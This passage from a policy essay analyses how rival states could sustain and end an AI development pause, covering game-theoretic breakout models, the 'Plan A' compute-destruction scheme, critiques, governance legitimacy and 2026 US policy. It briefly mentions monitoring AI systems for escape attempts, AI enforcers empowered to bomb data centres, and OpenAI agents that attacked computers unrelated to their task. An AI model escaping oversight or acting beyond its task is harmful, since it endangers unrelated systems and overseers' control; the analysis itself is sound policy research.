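| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

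Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it and is willing to spend more on monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, even though the research does not slow a cheat down.

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is 3.45 months. Deterrence does not fail at month 31.8, because by then less than five months of the 36-month pause remain. The leader will restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up, and Gan's game no longer applies. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the follower needs to catch up even on the first day of the pause.

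Slow decisions also increase the lead the agreement requires, because the follower's catch-up time has to cover both the critical window and the time the leader needs to restart. If Washington needed six months to debate the evidence and restart its programme, the follower would have to be almost thirteen months from catching up, and the agreement could not start.

How similar the two countries are matters most for a return of authority, because a follower can build data centres during a halt. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterrence takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could reach an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

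In the main example, the follower's own research proceeds only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, and the rest of its progress comes from diffusion. If its research were equivalent to about 7 per cent of the leader's compute, with the same six-month lag, cooperation would hold only until month 8. At about 18 per cent, it would hold only until month 2.5. Applying the model to the United States and China would therefore require knowing how much of China's progress depends on American work, which nobody has measured.

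If the two rivals are also equal in capability, one that cheats is ahead immediately, so how long cooperation holds depends on how big a lead the cheater needs. Cooperation holds until month 12.4 if a breakout becomes decisive after a year's worth of full-speed progress, but never holds if six months' worth is enough.

### How far to trust the date

The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The result is also sensitive to the chances of catastrophe. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a full 36-month pause carries 2.3 per cent, compared with 40 and 10 per cent in the payoff table. With the scenario's figures, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join a race that would probably end in disaster. The follower therefore has no reason to believe the leader's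 threat to restart, and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough that the threat becomes believable, and cooperation holds from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, cooperation ends almost immediately because there is less to gain from it. In both versions, cooperation ends before month 18.9.

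Fear of catastrophe therefore gives a state more reason to pause, but also makes it less willing to respond to a rival that does not. Roussel and colleagues find a similar situation, which they call subversion, where the frontrunner fears disaster enough to stay paused while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. If both states are frightened enough, each pauses whatever the other does, so no threat is needed. This cannot happen with Gan's payoffs, because each country always prefers racing to waiting while its rival advances.

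A second weakness is the assumption that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the halted leader, but then it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field, at month 39.6. The date of 18.9 months therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable even to a follower that doesn't finish first, for example because it could immediately use that lead against its rival.

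Gan also fixes the leader's opportunity to cheat at twelve months, although the leader's compute grows too. If the leader's breakout becomes decisive after the equivalent of a year's progress at full speed, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring covers only the resources it uses, not the security risk of admitting a rival's inspectors. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several methods that monitoring would combine in practice. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. To check what the chips are doing, they might compare the work a data centre has recorded with the work it could have done, and rerun some of the recorded work in another data centre that both sides trust.

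Most of these methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one of them, a tamper-proof processor attached to each chip, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If they began only when the pause did, they might finish around the time cooperation breaks down in Gan's main example.

Even where monitoring is cheap enough, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to race gains nothing by stopping alone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two firms that lose all future profits if a disaster occurs, and think it might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, both racing and restraint can be stable when the danger is moderate, and restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems for longer.

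Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), suggests that better monitoring is not always enough to get a halt started. In its model, each firm decides when to stop for good and learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to follow its example in time. Detection that is fast enough solves this, but when trust is moderate, smaller improvements can make matters worse because each firm waits to see the other stop.

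### What this implies for national control under inspection

Gan's model gives some support to national control under inspection. Under full reversion there is no agreed monitoring, and the payoffs lead both countries to race. With monitoring, they can cooperate without trusting each other. If the payoffs are roughly right, a modest chance of detecting cheating is enough, provided the other country can and would respond in time.

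But a long halt is bad preparation for this arrangement. If governments regained control of their programmes after two years, under limits that kept both programmes at the level where they had stopped, deterrence would need about twice as much monitoring as at the start of the halt. Each unit of monitoring would probably also cost more, because the chips would be in daily use.

The most direct remedy is to stop compute from accumulating. In Gan's model, the catch-up time falls during the pause only because research capacity grows, so a cap on chip production like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would slow or stop the decline. Secret progress in algorithms, which the model does not account for, could still shorten the catch-up time.

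Negotiators could also write the window into the agreement. *AI breakout time* (2026), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, takes the idea from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The proposal would limit AI so that a well-funded team starting from permitted systems would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. This is meant to leave at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. If somebody leaked a better algorithm, the authority in charge would lower the limits again.

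This target measures the time to reach dangerous AI, whereas Gan measures the time to overtake a rival, but both concern how long others have to react. The proposal would lengthen that time at the start and try to keep it from shrinking. It would also require the painful step of destroying some of the strongest existing models, because its author thinks full self-improvement is only one to two years away.

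Deterring a breakout during the halt does not make the restart safe. Gan finds that a two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's programme. If both national programmes run to completion, the same pause cuts it only from 99 to 79 per cent, because the follower still has to pass through the dangerous stage with less safety knowledge. Returning authority to both states looks more like the second case. Sharing safety knowledge would help a great deal. In a related calculation, where only the leader pauses and both programmes run to completion, the chance of catastrophe falls from 94 to 47 per cent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety.

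## Plan A: rival states restart AI development under mutual threat

When two national programmes restart after a halt, each government has to believe that the other is not rushing. The most detailed proposal for managing this is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen and five colleagues published in July 2026. Its central scenario, Plan A, describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the plan without predicting that anyone will follow it, and gives it or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan, though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

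Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies, with no world regulator, and everybody can see what the others' companies are doing. The United States and China could also each destroy most of the other's compute.

### From the 2029 deal to the restart in 2040

In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. The two governments agree to a temporary stop in 2029, then let companies train larger models again in January 2030 because they are confident that nobody can steal the results. If they had lacked that confidence, they could have stayed paused for longer, according to Larsen (2026) in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. A ceiling on capability then rises at the same rate for both countries. By the mid-2030s AI systems match the best human experts, and development pauses at that level from 2035. For the next five years, huge numbers of these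 systems work on alignment in data centres where guards and other AI systems watch for escape attempts. Development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040, though the pause could continue if alignment were still unsolved.

Most progress in the 2030s comes from adding chips, while governments hold back new algorithms. Kokotajlo suspects that making a familiar kind of model larger makes it only slightly more dangerous, but that safety methods that worked on older kinds of model might fail on a new one.

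The deal depends on knowing where the chips are. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. The AI Futures Project thinks this could find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million chips, or roughly 5 per cent of the current total, to stay missing.

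The missing chips matter less if everyone else has far more. The AI Futures Project modelled a secret Chinese programme with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in a world with about 200 million, and calculated that the programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden programme could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the largest companies to get there in a few months, and so should fear having no deal even more.

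Developers would also have to publish their research as they did it, including training methods and the activity logs of their research data centres. They would keep the trained models and their customers' conversations private. Rivals would notice dangerous work almost immediately, and companies would have less reason to look for better algorithms that competitors could copy at once. Publication alone would not slow research enough, and Romeo Dean, another co-author, has accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

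Because research is public, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Plan A favors this because it prevents one company or government from gaining sole control of superhuman AI. But it also brings the United States and China closer to parity, where rivals were hardest to restrain in Gan's model and in that of Roussel and colleagues.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

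A country that abandoned the deal in the mid-2030s would have many more chips than in 2029 and could race much faster. Plan A therefore gives each of the two powers the means to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

Under Plan A, new American chips would work only while they kept receiving an encrypted code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Engineers might find a way around the codes, so as a cruder safeguard, American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of the Chinese army, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada.

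Suppose that in 2034 an American company starts training a superintelligence and Washington refuses to stop it. China sees the work in the public logs and objects. If its protests and threats fail, it stops sending the codes and moves to take over the data centres in Mongolia, where the American staff would presumably wreck the chips before losing them. The United States responds by doing the same to the Chinese data centres in Canada. Both countries are left with the compute they kept in storage, which is roughly what they had before the deal, so any race that follows is much slower than it would have been.

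The arrangement is deliberately expensive to use, so that neither government is tempted to use it over a tariff dispute. Using it should also kill few people. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, near Washington, and Kokotajlo thinks Chinese missiles landing there could easily start a world war. He expects host countries to welcome the income and influence, and would look for others if Canada refused.

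The name imitates mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had already applied the idea to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it mutual assured AI malfunction. They argued that a state would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing, and that this threat already restrains everyone. This arrangement requires no treaty, but states have to rely largely on spies to learn what their rivals are doing, and a bombing would hit a nuclear power's territory. Under Plan A, governments agree in advance to make such attacks easy and relatively bloodless, which requires each to leave its most valuable industry undefended against its main rival.

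### Why its authors prefer it to a complete halt

The AI Futures Project calls a complete halt Plan S and considers it a serious option. The group's main objection is that a halt would probably break down, perhaps within a decade or so, and the race would resume in worse conditions than before. Plan A is meant to use the time before that happens. Countries get rapid economic growth, which gives them a reason to stay in the deal, and researchers get human-level AI to help them solve alignment.

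Alexander gives other reasons for not waiting too long. A secret programme that is harmless after five years might be dangerous after fifteen. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, no inspection regime could find everyone who might be training one.

The first of these arguments assumes that a halt would leave the chip industry intact. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A could not destroy the chip factories and their equipment. The reader estimated that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would then take ten to twenty years, giving governments time to revive a failed agreement.

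The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. It worried, however, that a secret programme with 100,000 chips, which would be far behind the public ones under Plan A, could be the most advanced in the world if everyone else had given up their chips. The reader thought that spies would probably find such a programme and that other countries would bomb it. The choice between the plans therefore depends partly on whether a hidden programme is more dangerous than a large stock of chips held by governments that no longer trust each other.

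Nate Soares of MIRI also prefers a halt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as doubting that the plan would work as written, because people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares still thinks trying it might produce enough alarming evidence to persuade governments to stop altogether.

### How much faster a collapse would be

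The most detailed criticism of Plan A is *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It compares the plan to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry wood. The wood stands for the overhang of chips, and the fire for an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.

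In the AI Futures Project's figures, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that. It reaches about 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. An explosion would then be about 25 times faster in 2033, after two tenfold increases, and about 600 times faster in 2040, after four. One that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

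Larsen puts the effect of a tenfold change at six instead of five, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Repeating Forethought's calculation with these values gives the following times for a burst that would otherwise take a year:

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute | Time needed in 2033 | Time needed in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
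| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are much less reliable than those for 2033, because they come from applying an estimate for one tenfold change four times in a row. Some experiments also take a minimum amount of time however many chips are available. But the conclusion for 2033 does not depend on precise numbers, and Kokotajlo suggested that what would have taken a year might take a month by then. Gan's two rivals needed a response window of almost seven months.

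The overhang includes algorithms as well as chips. Companies publish new algorithms even when governments forbid their use, so a country that left the deal could start using all the forbidden ones at once. Each year, more companies and countries also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and any of them might start one because it feared that another was about to.

How much the extra data centres matter depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone anyway, making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse. But without the deal, a shortage of compute might have prevented an explosion and kept the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent. In that case, building the extra data centres could cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

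### Why a state might not carry out its threat

Plan A's protection against the overhang works only if a government would really destroy a cheat's data centres. It would have to notice the violation and act within days, before the intelligence explosion finished or the cheat copied its new models to somewhere safe. The cheat could also prepare by disabling the switches and readying troops to defend its data centres.

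Even a government that could act in time might decide not to. Plan A depends on China being willing to destroy American data centres, but Forethought argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons gives reason to doubt that it would. Nuclear deterrence discourages the United States from attacking Russia, because Russia would attack in return. The same reasoning would discourage China from destroying American data centres, because the United States would then destroy Chinese ones.

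If the United States cheats and China responds by attacking, both countries lose the data centres they would have kept had China done nothing, and the United States may still have copies of its improved models. China's compute would also fall from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. Under Plan A, China would have 20 per cent of the world's compute in 2040, against 35 per cent for the United States. The stored chips that survived an attack would be divided as they were before the deal, with 8 per cent for China and 80 per cent for the United States.

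An attacker would have to destroy its rival's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because otherwise the rival could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest depend on a government dividend funded by AI. A president who allowed the destruction to begin would therefore cut off most voters' income.

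A simple calculation shows why the threat weakens as the economy grows. Suppose that a country would lose a share *c* of everything it values if it lost its data centres and factories, and that letting the cheat continue carries a chance *p* of losing everything. If destruction removes the danger, it is the better choice when *p* is greater than *c*. A country with a tenth of what it values at stake would therefore act on a 15 per cent risk, but with half at stake it would tolerate a risk of 40 per cent. If the cheat's copied models still left a 20 per cent chance of disaster after the destruction, the country would keep on average only 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, of what it values. It would then act only if it believed the risk of doing nothing was above 60 per cent.

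The arrangement also becomes harder to manage when a third power catches up. If Europe put some of its data centres within reach of China and some within reach of the United States, neither country could stop a European breakout alone. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within its reach, and China and Europe might be cheating together.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the cost should be huge, because governments should accept it only to prevent something worse. But he acknowledged that they might lose their nerve. In his scenario, the deal has worked for several years, alignment research has made real progress, and a new American president favours AI. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but the danger does not seem great enough to justify wrecking their own economies, so the United States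 goes ahead and everyone else hopes for the best.

He considers this better than the present course, since the world would have gained several years of research and the risk would have to look fairly low for nobody to intervene. This is a reasonable argument that Plan A is better than no plan. But if a pause ends this way, the government with the most optimistic view of the risk decides for everyone.

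### Freezing chips instead of algorithms

Forethought suggests reversing Plan A, so that governments ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement collapsed, nobody would have a large stock of unused compute, and building one would take time. Larsen notes that limits on compute would also be easier to enforce than Plan A's limits on algorithms.

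The main disadvantage is that better algorithms may produce AI that is harder to understand. Current models often write out their reasoning in readable words, but a more efficient design might reason in long strings of numbers, which researchers call neuralese. With plenty of chips, developers could keep using the readable kind even if it needed ten times as much compute. New algorithms also leak more easily than chips, so a secret programme would benefit from them. Developers could reduce this problem by favouring methods that work only at a very large scale.

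Each side argues that its own approach is easier to undo. Kokotajlo says that a data centre can always be blown up, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Forethought replies that people will be very reluctant to blow up something so valuable. It would start with the freeze on chips, because governments could later allow more chips if they found algorithms too dangerous, whereas governments that had started with more chips would struggle to give them up.

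Forethought has the stronger argument if the goal is to prevent a renewed race. Chips that were never built cannot speed up a breakout, whether or not anyone is willing to carry out a threat. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of the plan that banned new data centres, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

### Who decides what counts as cheating

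A government can punish a violation only if it knows what the rules forbid, and Plan A leaves much of that unspecified. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the plan, objects that the plan explains in detail how each side could watch and destroy the other's compute but contains almost nothing about how the two sides would agree on what to allow.

The essay takes its example from the scenario, where a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, the ability of an AI to acquire new skills while in use. This would be very valuable, but safety tests examine a model before release and would miss anything it learned later. Chinese regulators think the research is acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. In the scenario, governments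 would generally ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, and those with more bargaining power would have more say.

The essay argues that countries rely on mutual threats when they have no agreement. Treaties usually limit the room for threats, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes was designed to do. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing what would happen before the rival used its power, and one question in the essay is whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The essay also suggests that a procedure would be hard to agree on, because China would tend to reject any that suited the United States, and vice versa.

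One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought public research and the threat of destruction would be a large improvement on the present, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose.

The essay's writer answered that the same threat could serve other purposes. China might trigger the destruction if its economy depended less on AI than America's did. Forethought's figures suggest that the United States might also have a motive, since destruction would restore most of its old lead in compute. In a nuclear crisis, radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but here the warning would come from experts who disagree about whether a piece of research is dangerous. Neither side could therefore be sure what would provoke an attack or whether the stated reason for one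 was sincere.

If the United States and China disagree under Plan A, AI development continues unless one can frighten or persuade the other into stopping. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a deadlock between them leaves the limits in place.

A shared procedure also would not settle what each country wants from the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China would find Plan A attractive because it gives Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspection would not resolve these objections, because they concern what the deal allows.

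### Letting AI systems enforce the deal

Forethought suggests a possible remedy for a government that becomes unwilling to carry out its threat. As the overhang grew, highly reliable AI systems would gain the power to bomb data centres without human approval when they detected a violation. A potential cheat could then no longer hope that voters, companies or a new president would prevent the response.

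Alexander describes a broader transfer of power around 2040. Once people were very certain that AI systems were aligned, they would give these systems control of what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, which includes nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders would still make everyday policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for anyone attempting a coup and would keep states from breaking the deal.

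In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how long such arrangements could last. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) They argued that computers could preserve a detailed set of goals without accumulating errors. They also argued that if most of the world's economic and military powers created an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue those goals for millions of years.

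Automatic enforcement would make the threat more believable, but governments would first have to agree on what should trigger it. An AI could count chips or measure the size of a training run without much dispute. Whether continual learning is too dangerous is a matter of judgement, and the two governments would have to settle such questions in advance or trust the AI to settle them. Mistakes would also be very damaging. If the system had a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying the data centres by mistake, it would have an almost 10 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten years.

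The timing is also awkward, because the overhang is already large by 2033 but the pause meant to make AI trustworthy begins only in 2035. An AI enforcer installed before then would have permission to bomb its owners' data centres when nobody yet knew how to align it. Waiting until 2040 would leave human leaders responsible for the threat throughout the years when the deal depended on it most. A simpler system that only withheld the codes would be less dangerous, particularly if the chips worked again once the codes resumed, but a cheater that had disabled the switches could ignore it.

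Whether states would still have authority depends on who could turn the enforcer off. If each government could disable it alone, a government planning to cheat would do that first. If the United States and China could disable it only together, control would shift from national toward joint, and other countries would depend on both. An enforcer that nobody could turn off would solve the commitment problem most completely, but governments would regain the right to develop AI only by giving up the power to decide how to punish its misuse.

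## What states can authorise and enforce over AI

An enforcer that nobody can turn off appeals to people who doubt that governments will carry out their threats. Those who want to return authority to states trust governments more. They think that only states have the right to decide what happens with AI on their territory, and that only states have the courts and police to enforce those decisions. But the right to decide and the power to enforce do not always belong to the same body. The United States might be strong enough to stop AI development everywhere, though few countries would accept its right to do so. The UN General Assembly can claim to speak for almost every country, but it has no power to shut down data centres.

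### Whose consent counts

International law favours states because it rests mainly on their consent. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty binds only the states that accept it, and it is void if a state signed it under an unlawful threat of force. If the United States and China adopted MIRI's draft treaty, they could refuse to sell chips to Brazil until it joined, but could not lawfully threaten to bomb it. Under the draft's provisions on protective actions, members promise not to retaliate if others attack a forbidden project on their territory. Brazil, as a non-member, would not have made that promise, and the UN Charter allows an attack on it only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

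The Security Council can bind countries that object, because they agreed to carry out its decisions when they joined the UN. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 ordered all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. The Council could order a halt to AI development in the same way. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could never force a halt on the two countries most likely to race.

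The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a deeper reason for leaving some decisions to states in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He argued that people owe each other economic fairness only when they live under a common authority that coerces them and claims to act in their name. A citizen has to obey tax law, but the state also treats her as one of the law's authors, so she can demand that the state justify it to her. International bodies have no such relation to individuals, because they are bargains between governments. If Nagel is right, a global AI authority could strike a deal over who gets scarce chips or whose companies restart first, but nobody could demand a just deal from it in the way that citizens demand justice from their own state.

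Other parts of Nagel's argument support a global authority. He accepted that people owe each other some duties, such as relieving extreme suffering, whether or not they share a government, and preventing AI from killing everyone would surely be one of them. He also expected any just global institutions to develop from unjust ones that suited the most powerful states, because people demand justice from a power that already exists. MIRI's Executive Council, with its two members, could be such a starting point.

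Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, asked in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) what would give a global body other than a state the right to rule. They thought the consent of governments was not enough, because many governments do not represent their people and a weak country may have no realistic way to refuse. But they thought it unreasonable to wait for a worldwide democracy. In their view, a body is legitimate if democratic states continue to consent to it, it does not persist in violating basic human rights, and it provides benefits that no feasible alternative would. It should also follow its own stated rules, and outsiders such as researchers and campaign groups should be able to find out what it does and challenge it.

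MIRI's draft treaty would do well on benefits, since no country can protect itself from somebody else's superintelligence. But it would do badly on openness, because its inspectors report to the United States and China, and the other members can only make suggestions.

States also have trouble meeting this standard. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, with almost three-quarters of the world's people living in the autocracies. Autocratic governments can sign treaties on behalf of their people without consulting them.

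Even a perfectly democratic government represents only its own citizens. If an American president lets companies resume work on superintelligence, people in Indonesia share the danger and have no vote. International law gives them some protection. In 1941, the tribunal in the Trail Smelter case, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged farms in the state of Washington, ruled that no state may use its territory to cause serious injury in another. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of the injury, which would come too late if the injury were human extinction.

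A global vote would not necessarily make AI development more cautious. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, finds that most developing countries have no frontier AI and care more about access to chips and models than about strict rules. Middle powers have also become less willing to regulate because they fear being left behind. Giving these countries a say would be fairer, but they might use it to ask for an earlier restart.

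### What control of territory provides

If a government learns that a company is about to train a forbidden model, it can withdraw the data centre's licence and ask a court to order the company to stop. If the company carries on, the government can have the grid operator disconnect the site and send the police to arrest the directors. Customs officers can hold back its next shipment of chips. An international agency has none of these powers and would have to ask the same officials to act.

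The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down, with almost no preparation. The simplest rule would require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, leaving none for training. A looser rule might reserve 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and require companies to publish that research's code and results so that they could not easily disguise other work as safety. A third rule would let companies use AI to help with their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

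The project's ideal is a limit on risk itself, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company that kept to that limit could still run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. The limit would also be much harder to enforce than a rule on how chips are used, because an inspector can find out whether chips are serving customers, but two competent assessors could disagree tenfold about the chance of catastrophe.

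Governments are better equipped to impose crude controls on AI than subtle ones. A government can cut the power to any data centre, but it may have to rely on AI companies to tell it when to do so. According to Chatham House, regulators mostly lack the computers and expertise to test frontier models themselves, and often have no legal power to make companies hand over information. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, which is less than major private laboratories spend in a week. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026.

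### Enforcement by exclusion

In *Outcasting* (2011), the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that a legal system can enforce its rules by shutting offenders out of the benefits of cooperation. They are answering sceptics who have long held that international law is not really law because nobody can enforce it, since national police cannot arrest another government. Courts in medieval Iceland had no police, but a man who defied them could lose the protection of the law, and nobody was then allowed to shelter him. The Church excommunicated offenders. Today, if a country loses a case at the World Trade Organization and keeps breaking the rules, the country that won may raise tariffs against it.

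Exclusion works when the group controls something the offender needs. For AI this could be chips, chip-making machines, cloud computing or the use of advanced models. A country that buys all its chips abroad would find it very hard to start a large secret programme after its suppliers cut it off. Each government uses only the powers it already has over its own companies, so exclusion does not need a world police force.

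Exclusion is a much weaker deterrent against a large state that expects to win. Suppose it costs the offender 4 per cent of its national income a year. If a breakout brings a decisive advantage within six months, the offender will have lost only 2 per cent of a year's income by then, and afterwards it may be able to dictate the terms of trade. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group that opposes a pause, argues that law-abiding governments could not enforce one against a sufficiently powerful state.

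If a halt prevents a catastrophe, countries that refused to join it survive too. Governments cannot withhold this main benefit from them, so they have to threaten to withhold another, as they did with trade in the ozone treaty.

### When separate states are not enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that a world of separate states could contain every technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he wrote that most technologies so far have been beneficial or mixed, but that one might by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. He argued that if technology continues to advance, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and among billions of people there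 are always some who would destroy civilisation.

Bostrom's black balls include weapons so easy to make that a small group could destroy a city, and technologies that tempt powerful states into destructive actions. AI could be both. Training a frontier model still takes a huge data centre, so for now the main concern is states and the companies they host. If better algorithms eventually let a few people train a dangerous model on ordinary computers, every state would have to police its whole population.

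National policing fails quickly if a single lapse anywhere is enough to cause disaster. Suppose that each of the UN's 193 members has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its territory free of dangerous projects, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all of them succeed is about 14 per cent. Bostrom considered the surveillance needed to do much better, with cameras and microphones on everyone, and warned that a tyranny could use such a system. National policing also doesn't help when the state itself runs the dangerous project.

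His argument implies that states can enforce restraint only as long as dangerous AI needs large, visible equipment and somebody can restrain the states themselves. It does not show that the world needs a single government, because a treaty with strong inspection could also make states cooperate.

### Asking the government to act

In 2026 the United States, the most powerful state, had most of the means of enforcement but used few of them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the White House's action plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance in AI, which the administration expected to win by leaving companies alone. An executive order in June 2026 took a small step towards oversight by directing federal agencies to develop a classified test for identifying the most capable models. Developers could then choose to let the government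 examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The main response to a summer of security incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only a start.

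Deadlines followed on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish. Companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

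Under the accord, the companies write the rules and choose the inspectors, and nobody can punish a violation. The government has not claimed a right to stop a training run. If a halt ended and authority returned to a state that governed this way, much of that authority would pass to the companies.

Congress is considering three much stronger bills, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI acts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. MONITOR would go furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval for every advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would put the administration's current practice into law. FRONTIER would set no binding safety standards, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take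 18 months to start.

Pressure for binding rules has come from both outside and inside AI companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory government standards and for independent audits (ARI, 2026). Earlier, in July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic had written in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development.

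Companies may ask for limits that they could adopt themselves because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Some kinds of agreement between competitors are also legally difficult, so Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordination within democracies would need government support. He asked for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. His plan starts with outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, moves on to common limits for companies in democratic countries, and then seeks agreement with authoritarian governments.

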